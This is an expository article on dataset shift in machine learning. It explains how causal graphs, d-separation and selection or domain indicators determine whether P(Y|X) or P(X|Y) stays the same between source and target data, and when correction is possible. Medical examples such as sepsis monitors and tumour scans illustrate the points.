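# Causal graphs and dataset shift: using conditional independence to decide what can be corrected

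## Source data, target data and causal graphs

Supervised machine learning uses examples of inputs X and outcomes Y to fit a rule that predicts Y from X. The rule can be expected to work on new cases only if they come from the same population as the examples, and often they do not. For example, a hospital may buy a diagnostic model that another hospital developed, or a study may recruit volunteers who are younger and healthier than the patients who will later need the test. The labelled examples used for training are the source data, and the cases to which the model will be applied are the target population. Dataset shift is a difference between the two in the joint distribution of X and Y. Causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, help to work out which parts of that distribution should stay the same, and so whether it is possible to correct for the rest.

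Kouw and Loog (2019), in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, illustrate the problem with heart-disease records from two hospitals. The source data come from a hospital in Budapest and the target data from one in Long Beach, California. The task is to predict heart disease from age and cholesterol. The Budapest patients are younger on average, and a linear classifier that works well for them works poorly for the Long Beach patients. The analyst has diagnoses for the Budapest patients but only ages and cholesterol levels for the Long Beach patients, so the target data are unlabelled. This is common because inputs are usually easier to collect than outcomes.

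The analyst has n pairs (x, y) drawn from P_source(X, Y) and m inputs drawn from P_target(X). The analyst wants a predictor with low average loss under P_target(X, Y), but has no (x, y) pairs from that distribution.

A larger sample from the same source does not solve this, and neither does the usual check on held-out data, because the held-out cases were recruited in the same way. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, add that even an independently collected second dataset may have the same fault. If patients with severe symptoms are hard to recruit, for example, every study will have too few of them. They also describe a 2017 competition to predict from CT scans who would be diagnosed with lung cancer within a year. The scans came only from smokers with no recent pneumonia or similar illness. A model could therefore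 score well on the competition's test scans but mistake another disease for cancer in ordinary patients.

### Why the task needs assumptions

Suppose that X is 0 or 1 equally often, in the source and the target alike, and that in the source data Y always equals X. Here are two possible targets:

- Target A: Y = X
- Target B: Y = 1 − X

A and B yield the same unlabelled data, and both are consistent with the source data. Any predictor's error rates under A and B add up to 1, so a predictor that is always right under A is always wrong under B. Collecting more data of the same two kinds would not help, because it would also look the same under A and B. The target outcomes are therefore not recoverable, meaning that the available data and the analyst's assumptions together do not determine them uniquely.

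The same difficulty arises outside this artificial example. Kouw and Loog rewrite the average loss in the target as a weighted average over the source, where each example's importance weight is the ratio P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y). Estimating that ratio requires outcomes from both populations, and the target outcomes are missing. The analyst therefore has to assume something that simplifies the ratio, and every adaptation method's assumption fails in some setting. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, make a related point about choosing inputs: no amount of source data alone can establish whether the relation between a given set of inputs and Y carries over to the target.

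### Kinds of dataset shift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y | X) = P(Y) P(X | Y)

The standard assumptions each hold one of the conditional factors fixed. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give the example of a model trained on younger patients and applied to an older population. Covariate shift assumes that patients with the same inputs still have the same risk. Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same, as when a disease is more common at one hospital than at another but produces the same symptoms at both. A change in P(Y | X) is often called concept shift. A revised treatment protocol can cause this, since patients with the same measurements may now have different outcomes than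 before.

The names for types of dataset shift are not standardized. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) gives "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift.

These categories also overlap. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020) points out that, by Bayes' rule, a change in P(Y) changes both P(X) and P(Y | X). Suppose a test comes back positive for 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. Where one person in a hundred has the disease, someone who tests positive has roughly an 8% chance of being ill. Where one in ten has it, the chance is 50%. The test's error rates are the same in both places, so this is label shift. Someone who assumed covariate shift would carry the 8% over to the second place, where the correct figure is 50%.

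Unlabelled target data can show that P(X) has changed, but not why. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators notice that the inputs are distributed differently there and reweight the training data to match, but this helps little. The model fails because the second hospital's monitoring devices give different readings from the first's for the same patient, and the remedy is to calibrate the measurements. From the inputs alone, a change of equipment may look much like an older patient population or a higher rate of disease. Telling these apart requires knowledge of how the data were generated, which a causal graph can record.

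### Causal graphs and d-separation

A directed acyclic graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A variable's parents are its direct causes, and its descendants are all the variables reachable from it by following arrows. A variable's mechanism is the process that generates it from its parents, written as its distribution given those parents. If no hidden factor influences two of the variables, the joint distribution is the product of the mechanisms.

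Dockès and colleagues use a toy example with three variables. Y is the volume of a tumour, M is the dose of contrast agent that the patient received before a CT scan, and X is the resulting image. Tumour and dose both affect the image, so the graph is Y → X ← M, and

P(Y, M, X) = P(Y) P(M) P(X | Y, M).

Most of the content of such a graph is in its missing arrows. By leaving out an arrow between Y and M, the analyst claims that neither influences the other, whereas drawing one only allows for an effect. An analyst who suspects that two variables have a hidden common cause conventionally joins them with a two-headed arrow.

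A path is any sequence of connected arrows between two nodes, whichever way the arrows point. What happens along a path depends on how the arrows meet at each node in the middle:

- In a chain, A → B → C, A and C are usually associated. Among cases with the same value of B the association disappears, because A affects C only through B.
- In a fork, A ← B → C, the common cause B makes A and C move together. Grey hair and heart disease go together because both become more common with age. If age is their only link, they are unrelated among people of the same age.
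- In a collider, A → B ← C, two causes share an effect. A and C are independent to begin with and become dependent once B is known.

The collider is surprising because conditioning on it can make independent variables dependent. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, explain this with two independent coins and a witness who reports that at least one of them landed tails. Given that report, the second coin must be tails if the first shows heads, but is tails only half the time if the first shows tails.

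The rule known as d-separation extends this reasoning to graphs of any size. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either of two things is true:

1. the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Z;
2. the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. The two variables are then independent given Z in every distribution compatible with the graph, whatever the form or strength of the effects.

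Conditioning has opposite effects in two versions of the tumour example. In both, a variable S records whether a scan entered the training set. In the first version, staff discard noisy images, so the image X determines the chance of inclusion. The only path from tumour volume Y to S is the chain Y → X → S, and conditioning on X blocks it. Among scans with identical image values, inclusion therefore does not depend on tumour volume, and P(Y | X) is the same in the training set as outside it.

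Suppose instead that patients who received a low dose are less likely to be included. The path is Y → X ← M → S. Because X is a collider, the path is blocked and tumour volume is unrelated to inclusion, but conditioning on X opens the path. In the simulation, the image value is the tumour volume plus the dose plus some noise, so for a given image value a higher dose implies a smaller tumour. Patients in the training set had higher doses on average, so at any given image value their tumours tend to be smaller than those of the patients left out. An analyst who wants to predict Y from X cannot avoid this, because predicting Y from X means conditioning on X.

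Variables that are d-separated are independent, but variables joined by an open path can also be independent if effects along different routes cancel. For example, let B = A + noise and C = A − B + noise, with separate noise terms. The direct effect of A on C is +1 and the effect through B is −1, so C is independent of A even though an arrow joins them. The faithfulness assumption rules out such cases by requiring that every independence in the distribution correspond to a d-separation in the graph. Kostin and colleagues observe the same asymmetry for dataset shift. If a set of inputs d-separates Y from the variable that marks the shift, the distribution of Y given those inputs is the same in source and target, but the converse needs faithfulness. If a path is open, P(Y | X) may still be the same in both, but the graph does not guarantee it.

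### Two ways to draw a selection variable

A selection variable is a node that records how source and target differ. It comes in two forms, which describe different situations.

The source data contain some members of a single population. The sampling indicator, S, is 1 for those members and 0 for the rest, and whatever influences entry into the data has an arrow pointing into S. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, mention studies of how a training programme affects earnings, in which people with higher incomes are more inclined to report them, so the graph needs an arrow from earnings to S. The source data then come from P(X, Y | S = 1), which may differ from the population distribution P(X, Y) because of selection. If X and Y both influence S, then S is a collider. The source data are already conditioned on S, so X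 and Y can be associated in the data even if they are unrelated in the population.

The domain indicator, D, has an arrow to each variable whose mechanism may differ between source and target. Pearl and Bareinboim call such graphs selection diagrams and introduce them with the example of a study carried out in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York. New Yorkers in the example are older on average, so the diagram has an arrow from D to age. It has no arrow from D to the outcome, which makes the substantive assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. If D had an arrow to every variable, the two populations would share no mechanism, and no results could be carried from one to the other. Unlike S, D is a label for a setting, and Butler and colleagues give such labels no probability distribution.

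Which variable the arrow from D points to can matter a great deal, and the data may not determine it. In a variation on the same example, age is not recorded, and the cities differ in language proficiency, which goes with age but has no effect on the outcome. New Yorkers may be older, in which case the arrow points to age and the Los Angeles result may need adjusting. Alternatively, the age distributions may match and New Yorkers may acquire the skill earlier in life, in which case the arrow points to language proficiency and the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. The recorded data are compatible with both explanations.

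As a rule of thumb, S suits differences that arise from how a dataset was assembled, and D suits differences between places, periods or instruments. One diagram can contain both, as *A Causal Framework for Making Individualized Treatment Decisions in Oncology* notes. In either case, the test is whether X d-separates Y from the selection variable.

Many papers use the letter S for both the variable with outgoing arrows and the variable with incoming arrows, so the direction of the arrows is the safest way to tell them apart. Pearl and Bareinboim used S for the variable with outgoing arrows in one 2014 paper and for the variable with incoming arrows in another that year, written with Tian. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) uses S for both but draws the one with outgoing arrows as a square.

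A sampling indicator also leaves open what "the target" is. It may be the whole population, including the units that supplied the source data, or only the unselected part. Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability of clinical prediction*, consider a cardiovascular model built on patients in Manchester hospitals. If the model is meant for all UK hospitals, the target contains the source. If it is meant for the hospitals outside Manchester, it does not. (Patients in primary care, their other example, belong to a separate population, for which a domain indicator is the more natural choice.)

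For P(Y | X) the distinction is irrelevant when Y is independent of S given X, because the selected, the unselected and the population as a whole then all share the same conditional distribution. Otherwise the whole population is a mixture:

P(y | x) = P(y | x, S = 1) P(S = 1 | x) + P(y | x, S = 0) P(S = 0 | x)

Suppose that, among patients with certain inputs, a fifth enter the source data, and that the risk is 10% for them and 30% for the rest. The correct risk estimate for these inputs is 26% if the target is the whole population and 30% if it is the unselected part. The choice of target also affects the importance weights, even when the independence holds, because the two targets have different distributions of X. If the source is a tiny fraction of the population, the two targets nearly coincide and the choice between them can be ignored.

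### Positivity

Correction also requires positivity, which means that every kind of unit in the target population has some chance of appearing in the source data. Formally, P(S = 1 | x) must be above zero for every value x of the inputs X that occurs in the target, where S = 1 indicates that a unit was sampled into the source data. Dockès and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts heart failure from sex and other inputs. If the training set has too many men, the analyst can give the women in it more weight, but if it contains only men, reweighting can't help because there are no women to weight. It does no harm if the source also contains kinds of unit that the target lacks.

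A causal graph does not show whether positivity holds, so positivity can fail even when every arrow is correct. In the all-male dataset, covariate shift may hold exactly, so that women with given characteristics face the same risk in both populations, but the source data would still contain no information about that risk. A model will still produce predictions for women, but they rest on the assumption that the pattern among men also applies to women. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents a theorem that covariate shift is not sufficient for successful adaptation, even when a single predictor does well in both populations. An analyst can partly check positivity in the inputs, unlike most of the assumptions in a graph, by comparing the source inputs with the unlabelled target data and looking for regions that contain only target data.

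## Reading from the graph which distribution stays the same

Covariate shift means that Y is independent of the selection variable given X, and label shift means that X is independent of the selection variable given Y. An analyst can check either condition on a causal graph by tracing every path that ends at the selection variable. The tumour example of Dockès and colleagues is small enough to check by arithmetic as well.

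### Three rules for choosing scans

In this example X = Y + M + noise, where Y is the tumour volume, M the contrast dose and X the image value. If scans enter the training set at random, no arrow points into S and there is no dataset shift. If staff discard poor images, P(Y | X) stays the same, as explained above. If scans of patients given a low dose enter the training set less often, P(Y | X) can change, because conditioning on X opens the path Y → X ← M → S.

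Suppose there is no noise, volumes of 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and so are doses of 1 and 2. An image value of 3 then comes equally often from volume 2 with dose 1 and from volume 1 with dose 2, so the average volume behind it is 1.5. If staff discard half of all images with the value 3, both combinations lose half their cases and the average is still 1.5. If half of the low-dose patients drop out instead, only the larger tumours behind that value lose cases, so the average falls to 1.33, and a model trained on those scans will learn this lower value.

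Bayes' rule gives the general form:

P(y | x, S = 1) = P(y | x) × P(S = 1 | x, y) / P(S = 1 | x)

Selection multiplies the true conditional probability by a ratio. The ratio is 1 if, among units with the same inputs, the outcome makes no difference to the chance of entry. Under the dose rule, a scan with image value 3 and volume 2 enters with probability 0.5, while scans with that image value enter with probability 0.75 on average. The ratio is 2/3, so the share of larger tumours falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, draw the consequence for prediction: the best possible model for the selected data is also right for the whole population if its inputs d-separate Y from S. (The converse holds too, in a sense that needs a separate proof.)

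The dose rule does less harm if the hospital recorded the dose. An image value of 3 with a dose of 1 means a volume of 2, both in the training set and outside it. In the graph, the dose M is the middle of the fork X ← M → S, so adding M to the inputs blocks the path opened by conditioning on X.

### The basic graphs

With only X, Y and one selection variable, there are few graphs to consider. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) covers most of them for models that predict a label Y from an image X, and the examples below follow that paper. "Same" means that the graph guarantees that the conditional distribution is identical in source and target.

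| Graph | Path to check | Y given X | X given Y | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y and X → S | Y ← X → S, a fork at X | same | may change | Staff discard noisy scans, and readers outline tumours on the rest |
| Y → X and X → S | Y → X → S, a chain through X | same | may change | Only moles that look suspicious go to biopsy |
| X → Y and Y → S | X → Y → S, a chain through Y | may change | same | An archive drops scans whose outlines failed a check |
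| Y → X and Y → S | X ← Y → S, a fork at Y | may change | same | A study recruits as many patients as healthy people |
| X → S ← Y | An arrow into S from each | may change | may change | Curators pick benchmark cases by image and label together |
| D → X → Y | A chain through X | same | may change | Target patients are older, and readers label images as before |
| D → Y → X | A chain through Y | may change | same | The disease is more common in the target |
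| D → X ← Y | A collider at X | may change | may change | Another scanner gives different images of the same disease |
| D → Y ← X | A collider at Y | may change | may change | Another hospital grades the same image on a different scale |

In *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (2018), an arrow from a domain indicator allows a mechanism to vary arbitrarily, which includes not varying at all. For example, two hospitals with different scanners may still happen to produce interchangeable images.

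A "same" entry does not guarantee positivity. In the biopsy example, a mole that looks harmless to every dermatologist never gets a biopsy, so the source data have no outcomes for such moles. The entry also depends on the assumption that dermatologists base their suspicion on the image alone. If they also refer patients because melanoma runs in the family, a second path runs from the disease to S, and conditioning on the image does not block it.

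When selection depends only on the outcome, it multiplies the odds of Y = 1 by the same factor at every value of X. In one of Pfohl and colleagues' simulations, units with Y = 1 enter the source data with probability 0.8 and units with Y = 0 with probability 0.4. By the formula above, this doubles the odds, so a true risk of 20% appears as 33% and a true risk of 50% as 67%. An analyst who knows or can estimate how common the outcome is in the target can therefore correct every prediction with the same adjustment.

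That regularity disappears when selection also depends on something else. In another of their simulations, units with Y = 1 enter with probability 0.5 in one subgroup and 0.25 in the other, while units with Y = 0 enter with probability 0.8 in both. A true risk of 20% then appears as about 14% in the first subgroup and 7% in the second. The model understates everyone's risk, but more so in the second subgroup. Testing on held-out source data cannot reveal this understatement or the difference between subgroups.

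For selection on both X and Y, Butler and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts readmission for heart failure, with severe asthma among its inputs. The two conditions are unrelated in the general population, but both lead to hospital admission, and the training data contain only admitted patients. Suppose, as an extreme case, that each condition affects one person in ten and that the hospital admits everyone with either condition and nobody else. Then 10% of the admitted patients with asthma have heart failure, compared with all of those without asthma, because they would not otherwise have been admitted. Asthma therefore looks strongly protective. This spurious association depends on the admission policy, and would be weaker at a community hospital with a more inclusive one.

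In the last two rows of the table, both conditional distributions change, but one marginal distribution stays the same: P(Y) with D → X ← Y, and P(X) with D → Y ← X. The change in the second graph is particularly easy to miss, because the unlabelled target data look exactly like the source inputs even though the labels now follow a different rule. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy for such a change unless the analyst can make explicit assumptions about how the labelling differs. Otherwise someone may have to relabel part of the data.

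With more variables there are more paths to check, but the procedure is the same. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, consider a study of loud music (X) and hearing loss (Y) in which recruitment (S) depends on disease status and age. Age also affects how much loud music people listen to. Conditioning on Y blocks X → Y → S but leaves X ← age → S open, so the plain label-shift assumption fails. The distribution of X given both Y and age does stay the same. They also advise drawing such a graph in the order in which events happen to people, with the disease before recruitment, even though the investigators start from the disease and look back. A graph drawn in the order of the investigation would not show the associations that selection creates.

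Finally, a model with the correct P(Y | X) can still be less accurate in the target than in the source. Suppose the risk is 5% for young patients and 40% for old ones in both populations. The best yes-or-no prediction is then "no" for every patient. This is wrong for 12% of patients if four in five are young, as in the source, and for 33% if four in five are old, as in the target. The model does as well as its inputs allow in both, but the target is harder to predict, so a fall in accuracy is not evidence that P(Y | X) has changed.

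### When the direction of the arrow matters

In the table, reversing the arrow between X and Y makes no difference when S depends on only one of them, but with a domain indicator it changes which distribution stays the same. This is because reversing an arrow affects conditional independence only if it creates or removes a collider. Didelez and colleagues give the standard example of A → C → B and A ← C ← B, which imply the same independences, so no amount of observational data on the three variables could distinguish them. Turning X → Y → S into X ← Y → S replaces a chain with a fork, and conditioning on Y blocks both. But reversing the second arrow in D → X → Y gives D → X ← Y, where X is a collider.

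An analyst who assumes covariate shift between two hospitals may therefore be making a causal assumption without noticing it. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, point out that if something external changes the distribution of the inputs, assuming covariate shift implicitly treats all the inputs as causes of the outcome. This is natural when predicting a heart attack from smoking and age, but strange when diagnosing an infection from a fever, because the infection causes the fever.

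Many models use both kinds of input. Von Kügelgen and colleagues take the example of a disease Y with risk factors C, such as smoking, and symptoms E. The domain indicator points only to the risk factors, so the graph is D → C → Y → E, and Bayes' rule gives

P(y | c, e) = P(y | c) P(e | y) / Σ P(y′ | c) P(e | y′),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes y′. Both factors on the right are mechanisms that D does not affect, so covariate shift holds even though one of the inputs is an effect. If patients in one region also report their symptoms differently, D gains an arrow to E, P(e | y) differs between regions, and covariate shift fails. What matters is thus which inputs the domain affects, and whether those inputs are causes or effects of Y. (A separate line of research asks how the causal direction affects the usefulness of unlabelled data.)

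Castro and colleagues propose finding the direction of the arrow between an image and its label by imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before the label existed. If the label could have come out differently, the image is a cause of the label. Editing a picture of a mole would not have changed a biopsy result, so the arrow runs from the disease to the picture. It might well have changed a dermatologist's verdict of "benign" or "suspicious" reached by looking at the picture, so in that case the arrow runs from the picture to the verdict. The direction can differ in this way even when the images are identical. If a clinic buys a new camera, P(Y | X) can stay the same for a model that predicts the dermatologist's verdict, provided that the dermatologist judges the new pictures by the same rule, but it may change for a model that predicts the biopsy result.

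The test does not give a clear answer for some labels. A radiologist's report depends on the scan, but Castro and colleagues note that it may also reflect blood tests and other results the radiologist has seen. The scan is then a cause of the label, but the patient's illness also affects the label through those other results.

### A hidden common cause

Let U be a hidden cause of both X and Y, such as the illness in the radiology example. The graph D → X → Y gains a second path between D and Y:

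D → X ← U → Y

X is a collider on this path, so conditioning on X opens the path. P(Y | X) may therefore differ between source and target, even though X causes Y, D points only at X, and U has the same distribution in both.

In Butler and colleagues' example, a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. One of its inputs is whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. Neurodegeneration, which nobody observes directly, influences both the prescription and the outcome. Clinics also differ in their prescribing policy. Some give the drug only to patients with advanced symptoms, while others give it at the first signs.

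Suppose that 20% of patients have advanced neurodegeneration, and that the drug makes no difference to the outcome. Suppose also that 60% of the advanced cases will develop severe dementia, compared with 5% of the other patients. If the conservative clinic treats all the advanced cases and no others, its patients on the drug have a 60% risk of severe dementia. If the other clinic treats the advanced cases and half of the rest, the risk among its patients on the drug is 23%. The risks differ because a prescription is much weaker evidence of advanced disease at the second clinic, even though the disease takes the same course at both.

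If a clinic assigned the drug by lottery, it would break the link between prescription and disease, and its treated patients would have a 16% risk, the same as everyone else. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) studies this extreme case. If the possible changes include one that cuts the link between X and its hidden cause, the causal function, which gives the expected outcome when X is set from outside, has the smallest worst-case loss. Without such changes, the ordinary conditional average may predict better, because the association through U improves predictions as long as it persists.

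A hidden common cause does much less damage when the selection variable is a sampling indicator. Add U to the graph with X → S, and the new path is

Y ← U → X → S

Here X is the middle of a chain, so conditioning on it blocks the path and P(Y | X) stays the same. The difference comes from the direction of the arrow at X. X cannot be a collider on a path that ends in X → S, because that arrow points out of X. But D → X points into X, so X is a collider if the path continues along an arrow from another cause of X.

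The same holds with X and Y exchanged. When selection S depends only on Y, P(X | Y) stays the same even if a hidden variable U causes both X and Y, because conditioning on Y blocks the path X ← U → Y → S. But if U is added to the graph D → Y → X, P(X | Y) is no longer guaranteed to stay the same, because conditioning on Y opens the path D → Y ← U → X.

This protection holds only for hidden causes that do not influence selection. If U also has an arrow into S, conditioning on X does not block the path Y ← U → S. The distribution of U may also differ between source and target. *When Shift Happens* (2025) shows that this leaves P(Y | X) unchanged if U affects Y only through X. If U affects both X and Y directly, P(X), P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(X | Y) can all change together.

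So the kind of selection variable matters as much as the causal direction, and it can matter even when two situations look alike. Suppose that the target scans in the tumour example are noisier than the training scans. If the target hospital has an older scanner, the graph is D → X ← Y and P(Y | X) may change. If the scanners are identical but the staff who assembled the training set threw out the noisy images, the graph is Y → X → S and P(Y | X) stays the same. This second graph applies if the staff judged quality by the finished image, because X then blocks the path. If they went by the scanner settings, their rule was closer to the dose rule.

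### One shift, several explanations

Butler and colleagues argue from such cases that a statistical description of a shift is not enough to choose a remedy. Their hypothetical sepsis model, which failed at a second hospital because the monitors there gave different readings, can be put into numbers. Suppose that a monitor classes each patient's reading as high or low. At the first hospital 10% of patients have sepsis, and the reading is high for 80% of them and for 20% of the others. Overall, 26% of readings are high. At the second hospital 38% are high, and nobody has yet established who has sepsis. At least three explanations fit:

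| Explanation | High readings | Sepsis risk if high | Sepsis risk if low | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First hospital, for comparison) | 26% | 31% | 3% | |
| The first hospital's records omit some patients with high readings (Y → X → S) | 38% | 31% | 3% | Keep the model's risks |
| Sepsis is three times as common at the second hospital (D → Y → X) | 38% | 63% | 10% | Adjust for the new frequency |
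| The second hospital's monitors read higher (D → X ← Y) | 38% | 24% | 1% | Calibrate the monitors |

In the last row, the new monitors give high readings for 92% of patients with sepsis and 32% of the others. The unlabelled target data are the same in all three cases, but the correct risk for a patient with a high reading ranges from 24% to 63%.

The table also shows why importance weighting did so little for the investigators in Butler and colleagues' story. Weighting the source data to match the inputs at the second hospital gives every patient with a high reading the same extra weight, whether or not they have sepsis, so the proportion with sepsis among them remains 31%. Weighting by the inputs can help a model that is too simple to fit the whole range of readings, but it cannot change the risk of sepsis at a given reading.

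Calibration works because it removes the effect of D on X. Let V be the patient's true vital signs, so that the graph is Y → V → X ← D. The monitor affects X but not V, and the distribution of Y given V is the same at both hospitals. If the new monitors add ten beats to every heart rate, subtracting ten gives the readings the old monitors would have recorded. Castro and colleagues separate the patient's anatomy from the image for the same reason. If the disease looks different in the target population, D points to V instead of X, and recalibrating the equipment does not correct the shift. Castro and colleagues argue that such a change cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about its form.

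Diagnoses from the second hospital would narrow the choice but might not settle it. Butler and colleagues list three ways P(Y | X) can differ: the mechanism that produces the outcome has changed, the distribution of a hidden common cause has changed, or selection has distorted the relation in one of the datasets. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, make the same argument about data that arrive over time. A patient may become resistant to a drug, which changes the effect of the dose. Or the severity of the cases may change, which alters the association between treatment and recovery but not the effect of the treatment at each level of severity. They warn that similar changes in the joint distribution can require different adaptation strategies.

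In simulated data with several variables, changes of different origin tend to leave different patterns. Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2026), in *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, explain one such pattern with a proof that holds for almost all parameter values in a broad class of models. A change in only the selection rule shows up in the variables that selection depends on and in everything upstream of them, while a change in only a hidden cause shows up in that cause's direct effects.

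For the sepsis model, comparing patients' ages at the two hospitals could similarly help distinguish selection from a change of monitors, since age affects vital signs. If the first hospital's records omit patients with high readings, they will also tend to omit patients from the age groups where high readings are common. New monitors would not change the age distribution. Similar age distributions would therefore be evidence against selection, but a difference would be only weak evidence for it, because two hospitals can serve different populations for many other reasons. Asking the second hospital which monitors it uses would be simpler.

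## When the outcome is independent of selection given the inputs

If the inputs X d-separate the outcome Y from the sampling indicator S, P(Y | X) is the same in the selected data as in the whole population. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that if X does not d-separate Y from S, P(Y | X) cannot be computed from the selected data without further data or assumptions.

### The recovery theorem

Their theorem states that P(y | x) is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if Y is independent of S given X in the graph. This holds even when the selected data cover every variable in the graph. "Recoverable" means that any two distributions that are compatible with the graph and produce the same selected data must also have the same P(y | x).

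One direction takes a single line. If Y is independent of S given X, then

P(y | x) = P(y | x, S = 1),

and the analyst can estimate the right-hand side from the selected data.

The other direction needs a counterexample for every graph that fails the test. The smallest such graph is X → Y → S, for which Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models. With selection rates of 0.8 and 0.2, the models are as follows:

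| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share with Y = 1, at every value of X | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of entry if Y = 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance of entry if Y = 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Share with Y = 1 in the selected data | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In Model 1, selection turns a true half into 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. In Model 2 the share really is 0.8 and selection is random, which the graph permits because an arrow allows an effect without requiring one. The selected data are identical, so any method gives the same answer for both models and is wrong about at least one of them, however large the sample. Unlabelled inputs would not help in this example, because X has the same distribution in both models and carries no information about Y. (Where X does carry such information, they can help under label shift.)

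For larger graphs, Bareinboim and colleagues construct a similar pair of models for each way a path between Y and S can stay open. Y may influence S directly or through a chain of other variables, or the path may run through one of Y's causes. Such a pair always exists when a path is open, so a single d-separation test determines whether the distribution of Y given the inputs can be recovered from the selected data. This was not obvious, because in causal inference an effect may still be computable in another way when a set of measured variables fails the standard "backdoor" test.

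Two of their graphs show how much can depend on one extra variable. In both, a variable Z influences X and also influences selection. Suppose that a survey asks pupils about their hours of private tutoring (X) and their exam results (Y). Richer families (Z) buy more tutoring and are more likely to answer. If income affects exam results only through tutoring, the path is

S ← Z → X → Y,

and conditioning on X blocks it. P(Y | X) is recoverable even though the survey has too many rich families.

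Now suppose that pupils who struggle with the subject (W) get more tutoring and also do worse in the exam. This adds the path

S ← Z → X ← W → Y,

on which X is a collider, so P(Y | X) is no longer recoverable. Among heavily tutored pupils, those from poorer families are more likely to be struggling, because their parents would not otherwise have paid. The survey misses many of these pupils, so heavy tutoring goes with better results in the survey than in the population.

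The theorem concerns only whether an error is possible, and the error may be small. In Bareinboim and colleagues' numerical example for the second graph, a true probability of 67% never appears as more than 69%, whatever the selection rates. In their construction with a chain of variables from Y to S, each variable added to the chain shrinks the distortion about fivefold, though never to zero. An analyst who finds an open path therefore still has to ask how strong the effects along it are likely to be.

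Analysts can also get around the theorem with extra information or assumptions. If they know the selection rates, they can use Bayes' rule to undo the effect of selection. James Heckman's two-step method of 1979 instead assumes linear relationships and normally distributed errors. In the tutoring example, a school that knows which pupils are struggling can add W to the inputs, just as the hospital in the tumour example could add the contrast dose. Measuring some of the variables in the whole population can also help.

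### What unlabelled inputs add

When the test passes, the source data give P(y | x) and the unlabelled target data give P_target(x). Their product is the full joint distribution in the target, as long as positivity holds. The same is true if a domain indicator replaces S, because the result depends only on P(Y | X) being the same in both populations.

The unlabelled inputs show how common each kind of case is in the target. Whether this matters for fitting a model depends on whether the model is correctly specified, meaning that it can represent the true relation between X and Y.

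Suppose the true relation is y = x². If nearly all source units have x = 0 or x = 1, the best straight line is close to y = x, which predicts 2 at x = 2 instead of the correct 4. If nearly all target units have x = 1 or x = 2, the best line for them is close to y = 3x − 2. A straight line cannot fit the whole curve, so the best one depends on where the data lie. A quadratic model fits the same curve in both populations, provided the source contains a few units with x = 2.

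Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) give the same warning about covariate shift in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*. Even when P(Y | X) is unchanged, the fitted rule may need to change, because a method that prefers simple functions will fit well where the source data are dense and perhaps badly elsewhere.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026), however, studies linear regression with constant noise variance and shows that reweighting does not help when the linear model is correct. In that case, the expected error of ordinary least squares in the target is no higher than that of any reweighted fit the paper considers, so correcting for the shift can only add noise.

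### Importance weights

The usual correction for a misspecified model is to give more weight to source examples of kinds that are common in the target. Let L be the loss on one example. Its average in the target is

E_target[L] = Σ P_target(x, y) L = Σ P_source(x, y) × [P_target(x, y) / P_source(x, y)] × L.

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. In general it involves the missing target outcomes, but under covariate shift the factor P(y | x) appears in both numerator and denominator and cancels:

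w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x).

Only the inputs remain, and the analyst has those from both populations. For example, suppose that a model is less accurate for old patients than for young ones, and that the target has more old patients:

| | Young | Old |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target | 40% | 60% |
| Importance weight | 0.5 | 3 |
| Model's error rate | 10% | 30% |

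The error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14% in the source and 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22% in the target. Weighting each source patient gives the target error rate without any target outcomes: 0.8 × 0.5 × 10% + 0.2 × 3 × 30% = 22%. To train a model for the target, the analyst minimizes this weighted error instead of the unweighted error.

If the source is a selected part of the target population, we can also use Bayes' rule to write the weight as P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 | x). In the example, old patients are one-sixth as likely as young ones to enter the source data, so each old patient gets six times the weight of a young one. If the target is only the unselected part of the population, the weight is proportional to P(S = 0 | x) / P(S = 1 | x).

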